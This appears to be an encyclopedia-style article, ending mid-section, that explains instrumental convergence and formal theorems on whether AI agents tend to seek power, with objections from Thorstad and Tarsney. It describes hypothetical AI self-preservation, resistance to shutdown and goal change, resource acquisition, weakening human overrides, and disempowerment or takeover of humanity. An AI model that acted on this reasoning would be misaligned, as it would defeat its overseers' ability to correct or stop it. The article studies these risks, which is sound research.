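# Power-seeking as a convergent instrumental goal and its conflict with human preferences about the world

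## Goals, means and power: the terms and the argument in outline

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that capable agents with very different goals will pursue many of the same means. Money, information and continued existence help with almost any goal, so a system that computes digits of pi and a system that manages a hospital could both have reason to secure them. Since 2008, some researchers have built on this hypothesis to argue that an advanced AI system might seek power over people without any ill will toward them, and that humanity might lose control of its future as a result. Other researchers dispute nearly every step of the argument.

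### Goals and expected utility

In this literature, an agent is a system, conscious or not, that chooses actions for the sake of the outcomes it expects from them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) offers a practical test, under which a system plans if an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming that it chooses actions using a model of the world. The Go-playing program AlphaGo passes this test, but a thermostat doesn't. Saying that an AI system "wants" an outcome means only that it chooses actions in this way to bring that outcome about.

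A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. If a woman saves for a train ticket to visit her sister, the visit is her final goal (or close to it), and the savings and the ticket are instrumental goals. If her sister decides to come to her instead, she no longer has a reason to buy the ticket.

An instrumental goal is convergent if it helps with a very wide range of final goals. Filing a tax return is an example from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Hardly anyone cares about tax returns as such, but failing to file one causes trouble that interferes with most other things a person might be trying to do.

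To say how much an instrumental goal is worth, writers on the subject usually turn to expected utility. This is the value an agent places on each possible outcome, weighted by its probability and summed. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × u(*o*)

Suppose a traveller has a job interview, and values arriving on time at 100 and arriving late at 20. The train has a 90% chance of getting her there on time, and her car has a 70% chance. She takes the train because its expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92, against 76 for the car. If she also carries enough money for a taxi, she can switch if the train breaks down, which raises her chance of arriving on time to 98% and her expected utility to 98.4. Having the fare is therefore worth 6.4 to her, even though she doesn't value taxis or money for their own sake. People who argue for convergence in effect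 repeat this calculation for many different final goals, looking for assets that raise expected utility for nearly all of them.

### Misalignment and orthogonality

An AI system is misaligned if it has or acts on goals that its designers did not intend and would reject. Carlsmith distinguishes this from incompetence by comparing an employee who gives a bad presentation with one who steals from the company, perhaps very competently. Only the thief resembles a misaligned system. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent, not misaligned, as long as it was trying to make money.

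An AI system can be misaligned without seeking power. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of them during certain storms. People in the other town could suffer badly, but the operators can fix the fault. If the system also broke into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted the operators when they tried to take back the grid, Carlsmith would call its behaviour misaligned power-seeking. He thinks this is the most likely route from unintended AI behaviour to existential catastrophe, because the system is working against the people who would correct it.

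A very intelligent system might work out what people would reject and still not avoid it. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued for this possibility with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Similarly, a locksmith can use the same skill to open doors for a householder who has lost her keys or for a burglar, and you could watch him improve without learning which of them he serves. One of Bostrom's own examples is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

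Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He can therefore allow that objective moral facts exist, and even that anyone who fully grasped them would act on them, because a system might plan very well and still lack whatever faculty grasps such facts. He also admits some exceptions, since a very simple system may have no room for complicated motives. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which goals engineers will produce or how hard it would be to give a system the goals they intended.

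### From "basic drives" to power

The modern form of the convergence argument comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued against the assumption that an AI system with a harmless goal will itself be harmless, using a chess-playing robot as his example. The transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the reasoning in everyday language.

The argument, roughly, is that a robot whose goal is to win at chess has strong reason to improve its own software, because it will play better for the rest of its existence. A careless change could distort its goals for just as long, so it has reason to study itself closely and make its goals explicit before it changes anything. It also has reason to protect those goals, since it will win less chess if it comes to prefer draughts. It has reason to protect its measure of success against shortcuts too, at least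 if its goal is to win games and not merely to raise the number in an internal register that counts wins. It has reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could then no longer play. Finally, space, time, matter and energy help with almost every goal, so it has reason to acquire them, and its goal of winning at chess gives it no reason to care who gets hurt in the process.

Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present by default, "unless explicitly counteracted", though careful designers might alter them. He also listed unusual cases in which a system would change its own goals, for instance by making itself value revenge so that others believe its threats. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the self-protection step to an example about chess and an off switch, and reported that his nine-year-old nephew could easily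 explain it to friends.

The most doubted part of Omohundro's case was his claim that self-improving systems will come to behave as expected-utility maximisers, because any other agent is open to exploitation. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will pay for one trip after another and end up where she began. Bostrom replied that an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having some incoherent beliefs, and may save effort. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adopts expected utility as a working assumption but is sceptical that capable agents must conform to it, and Carlsmith tries to do without it. The convergence argument itself needs only the weaker assumption that agents recognise useful means and act on what they recognise.

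In a 2012 paper, Bostrom turned the list of drives into a general thesis. He wrote that several instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and are therefore "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He named five such goals and attached conditions to each.

- **Self-preservation.** An agent that still exists next year can do more for its goal next year. This applies even to an agent that places no value on its own survival, provided that its goal reaches some way into the future.
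- **Goal-content integrity**, meaning that the agent keeps its present final goals. An agent with new goals will stop working for the old ones. For software that can copy itself, Bostrom thinks this more basic than the survival of any single copy. An agent might still change its goals deliberately, for example to make its promises credible to a trading partner.
- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning and better information improve decisions. But they cost time and effort, and an agent with reliable expert advice may do well enough without them.
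- **Technological perfection.** Better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values. Everything hangs on whose values those are: the mechanised loom was an improvement, though not for the handloom weavers whose skills it made worthless.
- **Resource acquisition.** With mature technology, matter and energy can serve nearly any purpose. Bostrom argues that even an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could use more resources to check its count again and again, if the extra resources cost it nothing. An agent that arrives after its competitors have claimed everything may have no such opening.

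He added that convergence helps to predict an agent's intermediate goals but not the particular steps it will take towards them, since a superintelligent agent might find methods that nobody had thought of. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, treats orthogonality and convergence as two halves of a single theory and examines it from four angles, including moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths.

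Power is not on Bostrom's list, and, as Tarsney points out, Bostrom and Omohundro make little explicit use of the concept in their papers. Later authors, including Carlsmith and Alexander Turner and colleagues, used it as a general term for the goals on the list, and the theorems of Turner and colleagues gave it a mathematical form. The term fits because an agent that survives keeps at least some ability to promote its goals, and resources, knowledge and better reasoning all extend that ability. Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as a stock of options. The more options an agent has, the more likely one of them is to lead to something it prefers.

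Carlsmith defines power loosely as whatever helps a wide variety of agents with a wide variety of objectives, and he grants that its usefulness then follows almost by definition. A more informative definition is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, which leaves open whether more power would help a particular agent with a particular goal. This definition also covers many things that threaten nobody. For example, a household that installs solar panels gains power in this sense but gains no power over its neighbours. The worry about AI concerns cases where the useful options include power over people.

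### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, and built it around an explicit argument about what could happen by 2070. Each premise is conditional on the ones before it.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power (research, strategy, persuasion and the like), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would achieve.
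2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems will meet situations in which they do seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
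5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will amount to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises hold at about 5%, an estimate he called highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The combined probability of many premises can be low even when each is more likely than not. For example, six probabilities of 60% multiply to a little under 5%.

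Disempowerment here means humanity's lasting loss of the ability to decide its own future. It could happen through a takeover, in which one or more AI systems seize effectively all power without human consent. Carlsmith's argument does not require a single dominant system, a sudden leap in capability, or human extinction, and none of its six premises refers to killing anyone.

### Four claims about power

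The first two premises concern technology and economics, and the last is largely about ethics. The part of the argument about power rests on a shorter chain of claims. Some writers add to it a claim about what an AI would do with people who stood in its way.

1. Power helps with most final goals.
2. Capable agents will therefore pursue power.
3. The world such agents would make conflicts with what humans want.
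4. Removing human opposition can cost such an agent less than controlling it.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. Bostrom's thesis runs the first two together in one sentence, with the word "implying" between them, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, prises them apart. Almost any resident of a town could get more done as its mayor, yet very few of them stand for election. Some have other things to do, some dislike what campaigning involves, and some don't think they would win. That power would be useful to them is a fact about their goals and their situation. Whether they go after it depends on everything else they care about, and on the price. (The behaviour can also occur without the usefulness. Carlsmith mentions systems that might come to value power for its own sake, for example because having it went along with success in training, but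 he sets them aside.)

An agent might also seek power and make a world that people are content with. A hospital director who fights for a larger budget every year is seeking power, but if she spends the money on nurses, her patients have little reason to object. Tarsney distinguishes several ways a superhuman agent's success could be worse than that. The loss of human control might be catastrophic in itself. The agent's final goals might be catastrophic once it had the power to achieve them, as with a system that turns the solar system into paperclips. Or the harm might come from its methods, if the best way to secure its power were to wipe people out or enslave them.

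The last of these possibilities leads to the claim about the resources needed to control or eliminate opponents. Controlling opponents means leaving them alive but unable to resist, by watching, restraining or disarming them. Eliminating opponents means killing those who could resist. A conquering army could do either, and its quarrel with the conquered population does not determine which takes fewer resources. According to Bostrom's paper, an agent that wants digits of pi would turn on humanity if it expected to get more digits by destroying people than by continuing to cooperate with them. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that the human ability to override an AI system hinders almost any goal the system regards as settled. That gives the system a reason to want the override weakened. It could respond by removing the people who hold the override, complying with them, making itself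 indispensable to them or influencing their decisions. On Clark's account, the choice depends on how the resources needed for each option compare.

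## Whether power helps with most goals: the formal results

For about a decade after Omohundro described his chess robot, the claim that power helps with most final goals rested mainly on similar examples. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They argued that in many environments more goals favour keeping options open than giving them up, whoever or whatever has the goals. This was a reply to some critics who had said that people fear power-hungry machines only because they imagine machines as people. The paper appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and several later theorems build on it.

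### POWER in a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is a simple model of an agent that moves among a finite number of situations, called states. In each state, the agent can choose among a finite number of actions. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action, not on anything that happened earlier.

A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. This function represents the agent's final goal. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy maximizes expected total reward after discounting.

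To measure power at a state *s*, Turner and colleagues ask how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here R is a reward function picked at random from some distribution, V\*(*s*, γ) is the highest total reward the agent could expect from *s* onwards under R, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent gets that reward just for being in *s*, so it does not reflect control over the future. Without the fraction in front, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

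Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. After shutdown, the agent stays in one state forever and collects the same reward at every step. That reward averages 1/2, so the POWER of the shutdown state is 1/2. An agent in the doorway of a room with two final states (states it can never leave) can choose the one with the higher reward. The higher of the two rewards averages 2/3, so the POWER of the doorway is 2/3. With *k* final states, the doorway's POWER is *k*/(*k* + 1).

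Now the agent can either shut down or walk to the doorway. If it hardly discounts the future, the reward it collects in the doorway makes almost no difference, and it should head for the final state with the highest reward. There are *k* + 1 final states, counting shutdown, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward. The room is therefore the better choice with probability *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 2/3 for a room with two final states and 9/10 for a room with nine. (This probability equals the POWER of the doorway because shutdown's reward falls below any value *m* with probability *m*, so the chance that it falls below the highest reward in the room is the average value of that highest reward.) An agent that cared only about the next step would compare shutdown with the doorway itself, and each would have the higher reward with probability 1/2.

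### What "most reward functions" means

The figures of 2/3 and 9/10 assume that rewards are independent and uniform, and nobody knows whether a future AI system's goals will be distributed that way. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on the distribution. They couldn't count reward functions, because there are infinitely many, so they counted the rearrangements of each one, made by shuffling which state gets which reward. They say that most reward functions favour an action if, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour that action as favour the alternative.

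For example, rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to shutdown and the two final states in a room in six ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in two of these, and a state in the room gets it in the other four. The split is the same for any three different numbers.

This sense of "most" is weaker than the ordinary one, because a tie is enough. It also gives every rearrangement the same weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that a reward function that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

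With this definition they proved two theorems that hold at every discount rate. The first compares two states, one of which offers everything the other does, though the places the agent would visit may have different names. The state with more options has at least as much POWER for most distributions of reward. The second compares two actions that lead into separate parts of the environment. If the part behind one action contains a copy of the part behind the other, the action leading to the larger part is optimal for most reward functions.

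The proof starts with a reward function that makes it best to go left. Swapping the reward of each state on the left with that of its counterpart on the right makes it best to go right. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour right as favour left. If the right side also has a worthwhile option with no counterpart on the left, then in some cases strictly more rearrangements favour right.

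Such exact copies are rare, so Turner and colleagues also proved a result for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For these agents, only where they end up matters. For any given state, most reward functions make it best to end up somewhere else. A robot might still pause in the middle of a room on its way elsewhere, but it cannot pass through shutdown if shutdown has no exit, so for most reward functions the best policy avoids shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, a ghost to the left might end the game at once, while thousands of other endings lie in the other directions. For most reward functions, it is then best not to go left, even though most of these functions have nothing to do with Pac-Man's usual score.

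Turner and colleagues give an example showing that optimal agents do not seek POWER by definition. From one junction an agent can reach three final states, and from another it can reach only two of those three. With uniform rewards, the first junction has POWER 3/4 and the second has 2/3. Going to the second junction is still optimal with probability 2/3, because that is how often the best final state is one of its two, and the first junction is then a detour.

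POWER also measures what the best possible policy would achieve, even if the agent doesn't know how to find that policy. By that standard, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some policy picks the winning numbers. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues offer a second measure, based on the best policy the agent can actually find. They describe an environment with five final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one action among an astronomically large number. If rewards are uniformly distributed, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has POWER 1/2 on this measure. This rises to 3/4 once it learns to reach the three easy states, and to 5/6 if it also finds the two hidden ones. On this measure, then, an agent can gain power by learning about its environment as well as by moving through it.

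All of these theorems assume a finite environment that the agent can fully observe, and the main ones also assume that the agent always acts optimally. Turner and colleagues expect the conclusions to carry over to messier cases, but they write that they have not proved that superintelligent systems will seek power. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that agents with γ near 1 would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

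### Decision procedures that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that decisions are optimal and considered any decision procedure with adjustable settings, such as a utility function or the rewards used in training. A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its settings lead it to choose from the first set, some rearrangement of those settings leads it to choose from the second. If there are always *n* such rearrangements, and they never produce the same settings twice, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first.

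In a small version of Pac-Man, the only outcomes are death by ghost, a cherry and an apple. If a utility maximiser prefers death, swapping the utility of death with that of either the cherry or the apple makes it prefer to survive. So *n* is 2, and four of the six ways to assign three different utilities favour survival. The theorem also covers a procedure that ignores its utilities and picks one of the three outcomes at random, since it survives two times in three. It doesn't cover a procedure that heads for the ghost whatever its settings. The paper's title could mislead here, because people wouldn't ordinarily say that a random choice seeks power. Most outcomes in the game require survival, and the theorem shows that many ways of deciding therefore tend to lead to one of them.

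The tendency to survive depends on the agent choosing moves for their consequences. In the opening room of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about exploring a temple full of traps, the player has five moves, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If a procedure attaches rewards to the moves themselves and makes the one with the highest reward, at least four times as many settings lead it to one of the other four moves as to the ladder. If those four moves were fatal, the procedure would die under most settings. But a procedure that attaches rewards to what is on the screen after 1,000 steps will leave the first room under most settings, because far more screens are possible outside it.

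Whether a program can be retargeted by changing its reward also depends on its skill. DQN, an early deep-learning program for Atari games, explored too poorly to leave the first room, so changing its reward could not make it go anywhere else. Turner and Tadepalli think Go-Explore, a later program that explores much better, is probably retargetable. A program that knows how to reach both a key in the first room and a sword further on may stay for the key when the key has the higher reward, but it will go for the sword if the two rewards are swapped.

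In "Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power," Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because engineers want methods they can apply to many different tasks. If so, they speculate, advanced reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, would produce agents that seek power in the real world for most settings of the reward. They also describe cases where the theorem doesn't apply or isn't cause for concern. A procedure might not be retargetable, or might be retargetable only over moves and not over outcomes. An aligned system might also have good reason to protect itself. For example, we would want a map-making robot to avoid being deactivated halfway through its survey.

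### Trained agents

Engineers use reward to change an agent during training, but the agent may end up with a goal other than reward. Turner and Tadepalli concede in a footnote that a network trained on a reward may not pursue it in new situations. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar, who worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, tried to prove a result about agents whose goals come from training.

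"Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" assumes that training gives the agent a goal, represented as a reward function. In every state the agent visited in training, the action it learned to take must be the best one for that goal. Usually many goals fit. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. An agent that reliably reached it might have acquired the goal of getting the coin or of getting to the end, and its behaviour in training would have been the same either way. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

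An agent may reach a state that it never met in training, where one of its actions shuts it down. Training did not constrain the rewards its goal assigns to unfamiliar states, so we can swap those rewards and the goal will still be consistent with training. In this model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. Suppose its goal gives 100 to shutdown and 5 to a state where it could remain indefinitely, and γ = 0.9. Remaining there is worth 5 × 10 = 50, so shutting down is better. If we swap the two rewards, remaining is worth 1,000 and shutdown is worth 5.

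If there are *n* states that the agent can return to often enough, every goal that favours shutdown has *n* counterparts that favour avoiding it. So at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit the agent's training lead it to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, the minimum share is 90%, the same figure as for the room with nine final states.

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions:

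- The agent learns a goal at all.
- Training picks that goal at random from all the goals that fit.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- Rewards are never negative.
- The agent gives enough weight to the future.
- From the new state, the agent cannot get back to any state it knew in training.

The assumption that goals are chosen at random seems the hardest to accept. Without it, the share of goals that favour power is not the probability that an agent will seek power. Training might favour goals under which the agent treats a shutdown command like the other commands it learned to obey, and would then rarely or never produce most of the goals counted. The assumption that rewards are never negative also matters, because an agent that expected only losses would do best to stop at once.

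Turner later came to doubt how much we can learn about real systems from his first theorems. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post that presents those results, and called it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He said the post gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, and he considered the work on retargetability more realistic. If he is right, the theorems still correctly describe which actions would serve which goals, but they are a poor guide to what a trained system will do. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it actually has rather than on rearrangements of them.

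### Tarsney's random agents

The theorems about Markov decision processes mostly concern agents that add up discounted rewards one step at a time, and a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares concerns agents that divide resources among regions. Tarsney wanted a result that assumed less about an agent's final goals and surroundings. He uses finite decision trees, in which the agent chooses the branch at some points, chance determines the branch at others, and every path ends in an outcome. A strategy for the whole tree gives each outcome a definite probability, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. The value of a position in the tree depends only on which lotteries the agent can still obtain from there.

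Tarsney's agent maximises expected utility, and someone who knows nothing about its final goals can treat its utility function as random. He puts three conditions on that function's distribution. It must be symmetric, so that shuffling the utilities among the outcomes gives an equally likely function. It must not rule out any region of possible utility functions. And the chance that the agent is indifferent among all outcomes must be zero, since such an agent would have no goals. He doesn't assume, as the calculation with *k* final states did, that utilities are uniform or independent.

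Tarsney then defines three strengths of convergence. A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses the higher with probability 1. Each definition requires this to hold for every distribution that meets his conditions. He also gives four definitions of what it means for one position to confer more power than another.

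| Relation | The more powerful position | Strongest form of convergence it satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | offers every lottery the other offers, and others besides | Strict |
| Interiority | extends the other's range of lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | would satisfy inclusion if some outcomes swapped places | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | would satisfy interiority if some outcomes swapped places | Strict |

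Suppose, for example, that one raffle ticket wins a bicycle, and another lets its holder choose either a bicycle or a kayak. The second ticket is more powerful by inclusion. A random agent with a definite preference between the prizes will prefer the kayak half the time, and so choose the second ticket. Otherwise it will find the tickets equally good. If it breaks ties by tossing a coin, it will choose the second ticket with probability 3/4 overall. An agent that prefers the bicycle has no reason to pay extra for the choice, so convergence here is strict but not absolute.

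To illustrate interiority, suppose a ticket gives equal chances of a bicycle, a kayak and a piano. A better ticket lets the holder raise the chance of any one prize to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. Convergence is absolute because anyone who prefers any prize to another will want the better ticket, and will accept at least a small sacrifice or risk to get it.

Dmitri Gallow objects that if power is useful by definition, as it nearly is on Carlsmith's loose definition, the claim that power helps with most goals is true but uninteresting. Tarsney grants that his results about inclusion and interiority are mathematically simple, but argues that they support several of the more specific goals on Bostrom's list. An agent that survives can usually get the same lottery it would have got by dying, simply by doing nothing, but it also has other options. An agent with free information can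 ignore it and act as before. Money, energy and computing power may extend an agent's options in every direction, though Tarsney thinks this case needs more idealisation. His larger worry is that both relations are very hard to satisfy. Most real choices remove some options while adding others, so neither relation can rank them.

The permuted relations compare more positions because they ignore which particular outcomes are available. Under these relations, a choice between a kayak and a piano is more powerful than a bicycle alone. An agent that is never indifferent between prizes will take that choice over the bicycle with probability 2/3, as in the earlier example of the room with two final states.

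But a larger range of lotteries doesn't always attract more agents. Tarsney gives an example, adapted here to the raffle. One ticket has chances of 1/2 for the bicycle, 1/3 for the kayak and 1/6 for the piano. The other lets the holder choose between two lotteries over the same prizes, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the bicycle and the kayak turns the first ticket's lottery into the first of these two, so the second ticket offers a copy of what the first offers, plus an extra lottery. The chance of the piano is always 1/6, so the decision depends only on whether the agent prefers the bicycle or the kayak. Half of random agents will choose each ticket, because the extra lottery appeals only to agents that would have chosen the second ticket anyway.

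Permuted interiority rules out cases like this, and Tarsney proves that it is strictly convergent. Suppose that a ticket gives a 60% chance of the bicycle and a 20% chance of each of the other prizes. A rival ticket lets the holder choose among three lotteries. The chances of the bicycle, kayak and piano are 10%, 80% and 10% in the first lottery; 40%, 50% and 10% in the second; and 10%, 50% and 40% in the third. If we swap the bicycle and the kayak, the first ticket becomes the average of these three lotteries, which is well inside the range that the rival offers. By Tarsney's theorem, more than half of random agents will choose the rival. Someone who cares only about the bicycle will still keep the first ticket, since it gives a 60% chance of the bicycle and the rival gives at most 40%.

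### Why no ranking by power is complete

Even this broader relation leaves many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no measure both ranks every pair and predicts which position a random agent is more likely to choose.

The proof is short with four outcomes, which we get by adding a telescope to the raffle prizes. The first ticket lets the holder rule out one prize, which leaves the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. The second lets the holder raise the chance of one prize to 1/2, which leaves the other three with 1/6 each. An easily pleased person with no room for a piano values it at 0 and each of the other prizes at 1. Her expected utility is 1 with the first ticket, because she can rule out the piano, and at most 5/6 with the second. A person who is hard to please values the piano at 1 and everything else at 0. His expected utility is at most 1/3 with the first ticket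 and 1/2 with the second.

Tarsney's conditions don't determine which kind of agent is more common. A distribution of utility functions can meet all of them while making almost every agent easily pleased, though different agents will object to different prizes. A random agent will then almost certainly choose the first ticket. Another distribution that meets the conditions can make almost every agent hard to please, so that a random agent almost certainly chooses the second. A complete ranking that puts either ticket on top will therefore give the wrong prediction for some distribution. Ranking the tickets equal also fails, because it implies that a random agent is equally likely to choose either.

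Tarsney considers one natural measure, the highest probability the agent could give to a set of outcomes, averaged over all such sets. Both tickets score 31/48 on this measure, yet someone who wants to avoid a disaster and someone who hopes for one rare success have reason to want different kinds of power. Turner and colleagues' POWER formula gives every state a number, but only after someone chooses a distribution of reward functions. If that distribution puts all the reward on shutdown, the shutdown state has the highest POWER.

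### Near-absolute power

These disagreements disappear with absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Someone with absolute power over the raffle could guarantee either winning the piano or avoiding it, so both the easily pleased person and the hard-to-please one would want that power. No expected-utility maximiser can do better in any other position. Real agents will probably never have absolute power, but expected utility changes smoothly as the available lotteries change, so the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty is nearly as attractive.

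How much an agent should risk for such power depends on how well it expects to do without it. Suppose its best outcome is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0, and that a successful bid for power would get it nearly the best outcome while a failed bid would leave it with the worst. An agent that can expect 0.3 without a bid should make one if the chance of success is above roughly 30%, but an agent that can expect 0.95 should do so only if success is at least about 95% likely.

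This is why the result matters most for very capable agents. Today even the most powerful people can't hope for near-absolute power, and seeking power usually carries large risks and rules out things they might enjoy, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks that if future AI agents live in a world much like ours, with many rivals, we may be able to predict relatively little about their behavior from the fact that power is a convergent instrumental goal. If some of them have superhuman abilities and a good chance of near-absolute power, the gaps in the ranking matter much less, since most of their possible final goals would make that power tempting.

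Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and he leaves open whether one agent's gain in power must be another's loss. He most wants to know how likely an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off. Calculating this would require well-founded assumptions about which utility functions such agents are likely to have.

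## Whether agents that would benefit from power would pursue it

The theorems describe what would serve an agent's goals, but they don't establish whether an agent that stood to gain from power would pursue it, or how far it would go. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, calls the claim that power would help with a wide range of goals Goal Realization, and the claim that many agents would be likely to pursue it Goal Pursuit. A third, stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

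Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He does pursue money in other ways, such as earning a monthly salary. So Goal Pursuit is true of him, as it is of most people, but we can infer very little from it about what he would do to get money. Few people seek great power in ways that seriously harm others, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people expect to fail and partly because most find the prospect unappealing.

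Thorstad's example, like that of the townspeople who don't stand for mayor, shows that agents don't always pursue what would benefit them. It is weaker evidence about how often they will hold back. Almost nobody has ever had a good chance of ruling the world, so we don't know how many people would turn it down. And since Thorstad stipulates that he would get away with the robbery, only his scruples stop him, and an agent without them would take the money. He concludes that anyone who predicts catastrophe must show that AI systems will be "utterly unconcerned with the consequences" of disempowering humanity. That seems to ask for too much, because a system that cared somewhat about people could still disempower them if it cared enough about something else.

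### Three objections to the theorems

Thorstad calls his first objection premise shifting. Turner and colleagues proved results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but the argument for AI risk needs a result about disempowering people. In that argument, shutdown avoidance usually explains why people couldn't just switch off a system that was trying to disempower them, which assumes that the system is already trying to do so. The theorems' use of the word "power" doesn't help, because POWER in their sense is a good position from which to achieve one's goals, and an agent might want that position to save the whales.

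An older theorem, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, comes closer to supporting the argument. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes their model, in which an agent adds up the value it places on separate regions of the universe and moves resources between them. The agent is willing to drain a region of resources if it is indifferent to what happens there, and prefers to do so if the resources would do more good elsewhere by its own standards. This could be catastrophic if people live in that region. But the result depends on how the agent weighs that region against the others, and Thorstad argues that instrumental convergence then adds little to a familiar debate about trade-offs.

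The best reply to premise shifting is that resisting shutdown already involves some power over people. An agent that wants to be sure of staying on has to guard against everyone who might switch it off, for as long as its goal lasts. A weak agent might do this by hiding a copy of itself, which leaves everyone else free to act as before. A very capable agent that wanted near-certainty might have to take away people's ability to act against it at all. This is a plausible route from shutdown avoidance to disempowerment, but it depends on facts about the agent's abilities and opponents that are not in the theorems.

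For his second objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that he calls Dreamland. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave the network, and each state is some harmless process inside the machine, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the rest of the environment offers. The theorem that implied most agents would avoid shutdown then implies that most would go to Dreamland. In the earlier example, 90% of random agents preferred the room with nine final states to shutdown. If Dreamland has 81 states, and an agent can stay in any of them, 90% of the same agents will go to Dreamland, because the best of the 90 states is nine times as likely to be there as in the room.

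This is a problem for defenders of the theorems. If agents would enter Dreamland, engineers can easily make them harmless. Defenders could reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that different kinds of sheep-counting are much alike and value them about equally, a response Thorstad has some sympathy with. But then we can infer little about what an agent will do from the number of states in a model, which weakens the case for shutdown avoidance because it also relied on counting states.

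A defender can answer by specifying which differences between states count. An agent whose goal concerns something outside the machine, such as next year's wheat harvest, would value every state in Dreamland the same as being switched off. The states it can reach by staying active in the world would differ in value, so it would avoid both Dreamland and shutdown. This answer works, but it gives up much of the theorems' appeal, which was that they assumed so little about goals. It is reasonable to expect goals of this kind, since companies train AI systems to get things done in the outside world, but that expectation comes from what we know about training, not from the mathematics.

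Thorstad's third objection starts from the point that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. The rearranged values matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with them.

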